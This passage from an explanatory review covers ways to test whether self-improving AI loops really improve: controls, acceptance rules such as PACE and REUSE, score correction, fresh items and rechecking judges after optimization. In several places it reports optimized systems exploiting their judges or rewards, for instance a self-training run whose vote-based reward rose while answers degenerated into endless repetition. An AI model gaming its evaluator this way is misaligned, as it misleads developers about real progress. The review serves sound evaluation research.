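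The second mistake produced the most striking result. The untrained model had failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. In a second evaluation, the same model solved seven of them, each exactly once in 128 new attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128. The model could therefore solve some of the "unsolvable" problems but had been unlucky the first time.

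Requiring two successes eliminated all seven, but the stricter rule still admitted false gains in a larger comparison. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model at the start of every training experiment, which gave them eleven evaluations to compare in 110 ordered pairs. On average, 5.8% of the problems unsolved in the first evaluation of a pair passed the stricter rule in the second, even though the model was untrained in both. Estimates from only four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to come reliably within two percentage points of the full estimate.

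Finally, they pooled all 1,408 baseline attempts at each problem and tested whether the success rate after training was significantly higher, correcting for the number of problems tested. None of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model showed progress on this test. On the 22 problems the model had solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's answers produced 8 to 11 improvements per run, and self-training produced 0 to 2. On the ten it had never solved, the difference was too small to be significant.

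The seven controls cost about $400 together, and $282 of that paid for repeated training runs. Three cost nothing because they reused existing records.

Testing an untrained model reveals noise in the scoring but not the winner's curse, because no loop has selected that model. To measure the winner's curse, Chen and colleagues suggest running the whole loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) used a related control, in which the agent's self-improvement machinery did nothing. With the machinery on, an agent built on one strong model solved 28 of 52 tasks instead of 24, and an agent built on another solved 34 instead of 29. These were single runs, and the gains could be due to chance even if no task went from solved to unsolved. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all be gains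 one time in 16, and five changes one time in 32.

None of these controls detects judge error that grows with optimization, because neither an untrained model nor a loop with shuffled feedback learns to exploit the judge.

### Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change

Two older methods can also guard against selection noise while a loop runs, by limiting what the proposer learns about the test. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues adds noise to its answers about a hidden data set, so no answer reveals much about particular items.

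Newer methods test each change before accepting it. An ordinary significance test requires a fixed number of items, and developers who check the result after every item and stop once it looks significant will accept too many useless changes. PACE, the test that ZayxShawn proposes, remains valid however often they look. It works like a bet on the new version:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same item, and ignore the item if both are right or both are wrong.
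3. Multiply the stake by 1.5 if only the new version is right, and by 0.5 if only the old one is.
4. Accept the new version when the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, so eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, which is enough to accept the change. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

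In the experiments with a planted harmful instruction, PACE accepted only the change that removed it, while the simple rule of accepting any measured gain also accepted changes with false gains. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3B model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the simple rule, but the simple rule's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. When the planted instruction was less harmful, so that removing it was worth only about 18 points, accuracy rose by 14 points under PACE and 18 under the simple rule.

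The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so a loop that tests 200 useless changes could still accept ten of them on average. It also assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the test items, which is no longer true when a loop reuses them.

Huang and colleagues' SealedLoop framework meets that assumption by drawing new hidden conditions for every round before training begins. After each paired trial, it calculates a range for the true gain. These ranges form a confidence sequence, meaning that there is a 95% probability that they all contain the true gain. The loop keeps a version once the whole range is above zero. The expected number of wrong decisions over 20 rounds is at most one. The method needs a large supply of hidden test conditions.

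### Accepting changes on a reused test

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE for developers who have to reuse their test items. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, the rule accepted. It sees no scores or failed items from the test, so the test can influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions.

REUSE counts every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Suppose a loop tries eight candidates a round and has accepted two changes before round 10. The two acceptances could have fallen in 36 pairs of rounds, with 8 × 8 possible winners for each pair, which gives 2,304 histories. REUSE divides a total error allowance, say 5%, among all rounds, histories and candidates, which leaves about two billionths for each comparison here. If half of that is used for the acceptance test and half for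 a lower bound on the total gain, a candidate needs 30 wins without a loss, compared with 11 in the first round.

The researchers compared acceptance rules in loops that improved a program for classifying forest cover. Each loop ran for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and 50,000 held-out examples measured the real gains. The table gives results from 30 runs per rule, with the numbers of changes taken from the loops that used 2,000 test items:

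| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Real gain, 2,000 items | Real gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Paired test at 5%, modeled on PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

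REUSE eliminated the observed false changes, but its final systems were no better than those the simple rule produced. False changes did little harm here, perhaps because the test was large, with 2,000 items. Even under the simple rule, the test score overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points.

REUSE may have done so much better than equal division because it lets a developer pick one candidate on separate development data before the test, which makes the allowance per comparison much larger. The way it divides its allowance doesn't explain the difference, because with eight candidates a round, the allowance per comparison is smaller than the equal share once REUSE has accepted one change.

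When a small set of items is reused for selection, stricter acceptance rules can do more harm than good. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, a paired test at the 5% level lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on question types, compared with accepting any measured gain. Choosing a winner on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average over four settings, and a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points lower. Neither average difference was statistically significant, but the study was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of about 3 points from the calibrated threshold.

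A strict rule for accepting changes rejects real improvements along with false ones, and when a loop reuses an evaluation set, a current version that scored well by luck already blocks many changes. The evidence so far supports using these rules to make a loop's record of accepted changes more reliable, but it gives little reason to expect a better final system. The rules also can't correct a judge that favors wrong answers, since a persuasive wrong answer counts as a win.

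### Correcting the score after the search

A developer can instead leave the search unchanged and correct the final reported score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SIREN, which starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and scores the weighted result on the other half. It then averages over repeated splits and estimates the margin of error by randomly reweighting the items.

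The researchers tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt on the shortlist scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

Those differences don't measure selection noise alone. SIREN weighted the prompts almost equally in these experiments. If two prompts had accuracies of 60% and 50%, the better one would get a weight of 52.5%. The reference value used the same weights, so it is close to the shortlist's average, whereas a developer would deploy the top-scoring prompt, which may really be better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can reflect the choice of reporting rule as well as estimation error. SIREN also needs its own pool of unused items, and its guarantees cover only the frozen shortlist.

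### New items, new conditions and new wording

Public test items can leak into training data, and even a hidden test set becomes less reliable if developers keep consulting its scores. Keeping a benchmark private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, reduces only the risk of leakage.

Replacing the items every round prevents a loop from adapting to them, but ZayxShawn objects that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labeled data. Testing for a 5-point gain in each of 20 rounds, at 310 items a round, would take 6,200 items. Realistic tasks take the most work to create. Cognition reports more than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, and at that rate one person would need about six years to create even a single set of 310.

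Exams written after a model's training data ends are an easy source of problems it has not seen. Xu and colleagues used the 2026 AIME because Qwen3-8B's data ends in March 2025. But the 2025 and 2026 exams together have only 60 problems. On the ten 2026 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on six, compared with two for self-training. That difference could easily be due to chance, although it was clear when the researchers combined both years.

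New items may also be harder than the old ones, as they were in the rebuilt ImageNet, so developers should score the starting version on them too and compare the gain on the new items with the gain on the old ones.

New items of the same kind as the loop's own expose luck and memorized answers, but not a transfer gap.

Rewording questions takes less work than writing new ones and can show whether a system depends on the original phrasing. The starting version again has to take the same test, because Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that changes to a prompt's template alone can alter scores and even rankings. Suppose rewording lowers the starting version's accuracy from 50% to 48% and the improved version's from 62% to 54%. The gain falls from 12 points to 6, so half of it depended on the wording. Someone also has to check that each reworded question still has the same answer. A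 reworded question tests the same content, so it won't reveal that the loop's selection set happened to cover topics the new version handles well.

### Checking the judge after the loop has run

A judge that passed its tests before the loop started needs rechecking on answers produced after optimization. In Huang and colleagues' driving loops, the critic initially picked slightly better routes on the training frames than the model's own choices. But during the loop, the critic's false-positive rate in an unfamiliar city rose from 16.4% to 38.3%.

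One way to recheck a judge is to have the starting and final versions of the model answer the same questions, then mix the answers together. People then mark each answer without knowing which version wrote it or what the judge decided. Comparing their marks with the judge's verdicts gives the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each version, and comparing their marks across versions shows whether the answers improved.

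Markers can detect a large rise in the false-positive rate with a fairly small sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 16% to 38%, they need about 60 wrong answers from each version. If only a fifth of the answers are wrong, they have to mark about 300 per version to find that many. Detecting an increase from 65% to 75% would take about 325 wrong answers from each version.

A developer can use the same marks to test the grader planned for later audits. If that grader accepts the same wrong answers from the final version as the judge does, its audits will confirm the false gain. An old set of labeled examples may not reveal this problem, because the loop can produce kinds of answers that the set doesn't contain.

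Programs can check thousands of answers cheaply, but only for the properties someone thought to test. The robot that stopped at the edge of its reach check is an example. People can notice unexpected faults, but they are expensive, they disagree, and a persuasive wrong answer may fool them too. When answers are short enough to compare exactly, having the judge commit to its own answer before grading reduces the marking needed.

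Signals from inside the loop can't replace looking at the answers. In one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the reward depended on the majority vote among the model's own answers. Between two updates late in the run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the model's answers agreed with each other more often. But over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself without stopping.

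### Testing whether the improver has improved

Some developers claim that their loop has become better at making improvements, as well as producing a better system. A loop's scores can't show whether the improver, the part that proposes changes, has itself improved, because the system it works on changes at the same time.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears 0.7 better although the two are equally good. To separate the improver's effect from the starting system's, researchers have to run both improvers from identical starting points with the same budget and audit the results.

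Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, compared a loop's original improver with a version the loop had rewritten. The loop, built on an open Qwen model, first raised the average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 points. The researchers then applied each improver separately to the resulting system. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, doing better on all four benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The scores came from tests and answer keys, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference.

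The second improver was better than the first, but the loop's gain fell from 10.9 points in the first stage to 7.2 in the second, presumably because the easiest improvements were already in place. Judged by those gains alone, the second improver would have looked worse. After five stages, the total gain was 26.2 points with rewriting and 20.7 without it, so rewriting helped over the whole run. These totals aren't a direct comparison of the improvers, though, because each was working on a different system by then.

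The result comes from a single starting point, and the loop had rewritten the improver using the record of the run that produced that starting point. The rewritten improver's advantage might be smaller on an unrelated system. The equal budgets also exclude the resources used to rewrite the improver, which Tan and colleagues counted separately.

*RSIFlow* (2026) applied five successive improvers to the same starting agent and found that they got better at some kinds of work, but not steadily and not at everything. On question answering, the first improver raised the agent's score from 34.5 to 44.6, and the last raised it to 54.1. On coding, the first two brought no real gain, while each of the last three raised the score from 48.3 to between 67 and 69. On tool use, none raised the score by more than about two points.

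*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting held-out gains against the number of evaluations, the tokens and the computing time used. It also suggests a control that freezes the improver but continues the search, to show whether a gain came from a better procedure or from more searching. These comparisons roughly double the resources a run needs and require an improver that works outside its own system, and they are only as reliable as the audit that scores the results.

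### Finding the cause of a false gain

An audit that combines unused items, realistic conditions and an independent grader guards against all four faults, but it doesn't show why a gain is smaller than the loop reported. To find out, a developer can follow the accounting in the theory section, with the independent grader in place of a perfect one. That grader marks both versions' answers on the selection set, then on new items of the same kind, then under the conditions of use. The drop from the loop's reported gain to the first of these results estimates judge error, and the next two drops estimate selection noise and the transfer gap. The developer can also run the planned audit grader on the same answers. If it gives a larger gain than the independent grader, it may share the judge's bias.

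Each measurement has its own margin of error, so small drops can't be assigned to a cause without hundreds of items. The table shows what each method can detect when used alone:

| Method | Selection noise | Judge error | Transfer gap | Audit grader with the judge's faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused items of the same kind, graded by the same judge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Untrained model in the same evaluation | Only noise in the scoring | No | No | No |
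| Whole loop with shuffled feedback | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stricter acceptance rules | Reduce it | No | Only with items from new conditions | No |
| Corrected reporting after the search (SIREN) | Reduces it | No | No | No |
| Items from new conditions, graded by the same judge | Yes, but mixed with the transfer gap | No | Yes | No |
| Reworded questions | No | No | Only dependence on wording | No |
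| Independent marks on answers produced after optimization | Only on unused items | Yes | Only under new conditions | Yes |
| Two improvers run from the same start | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | No |
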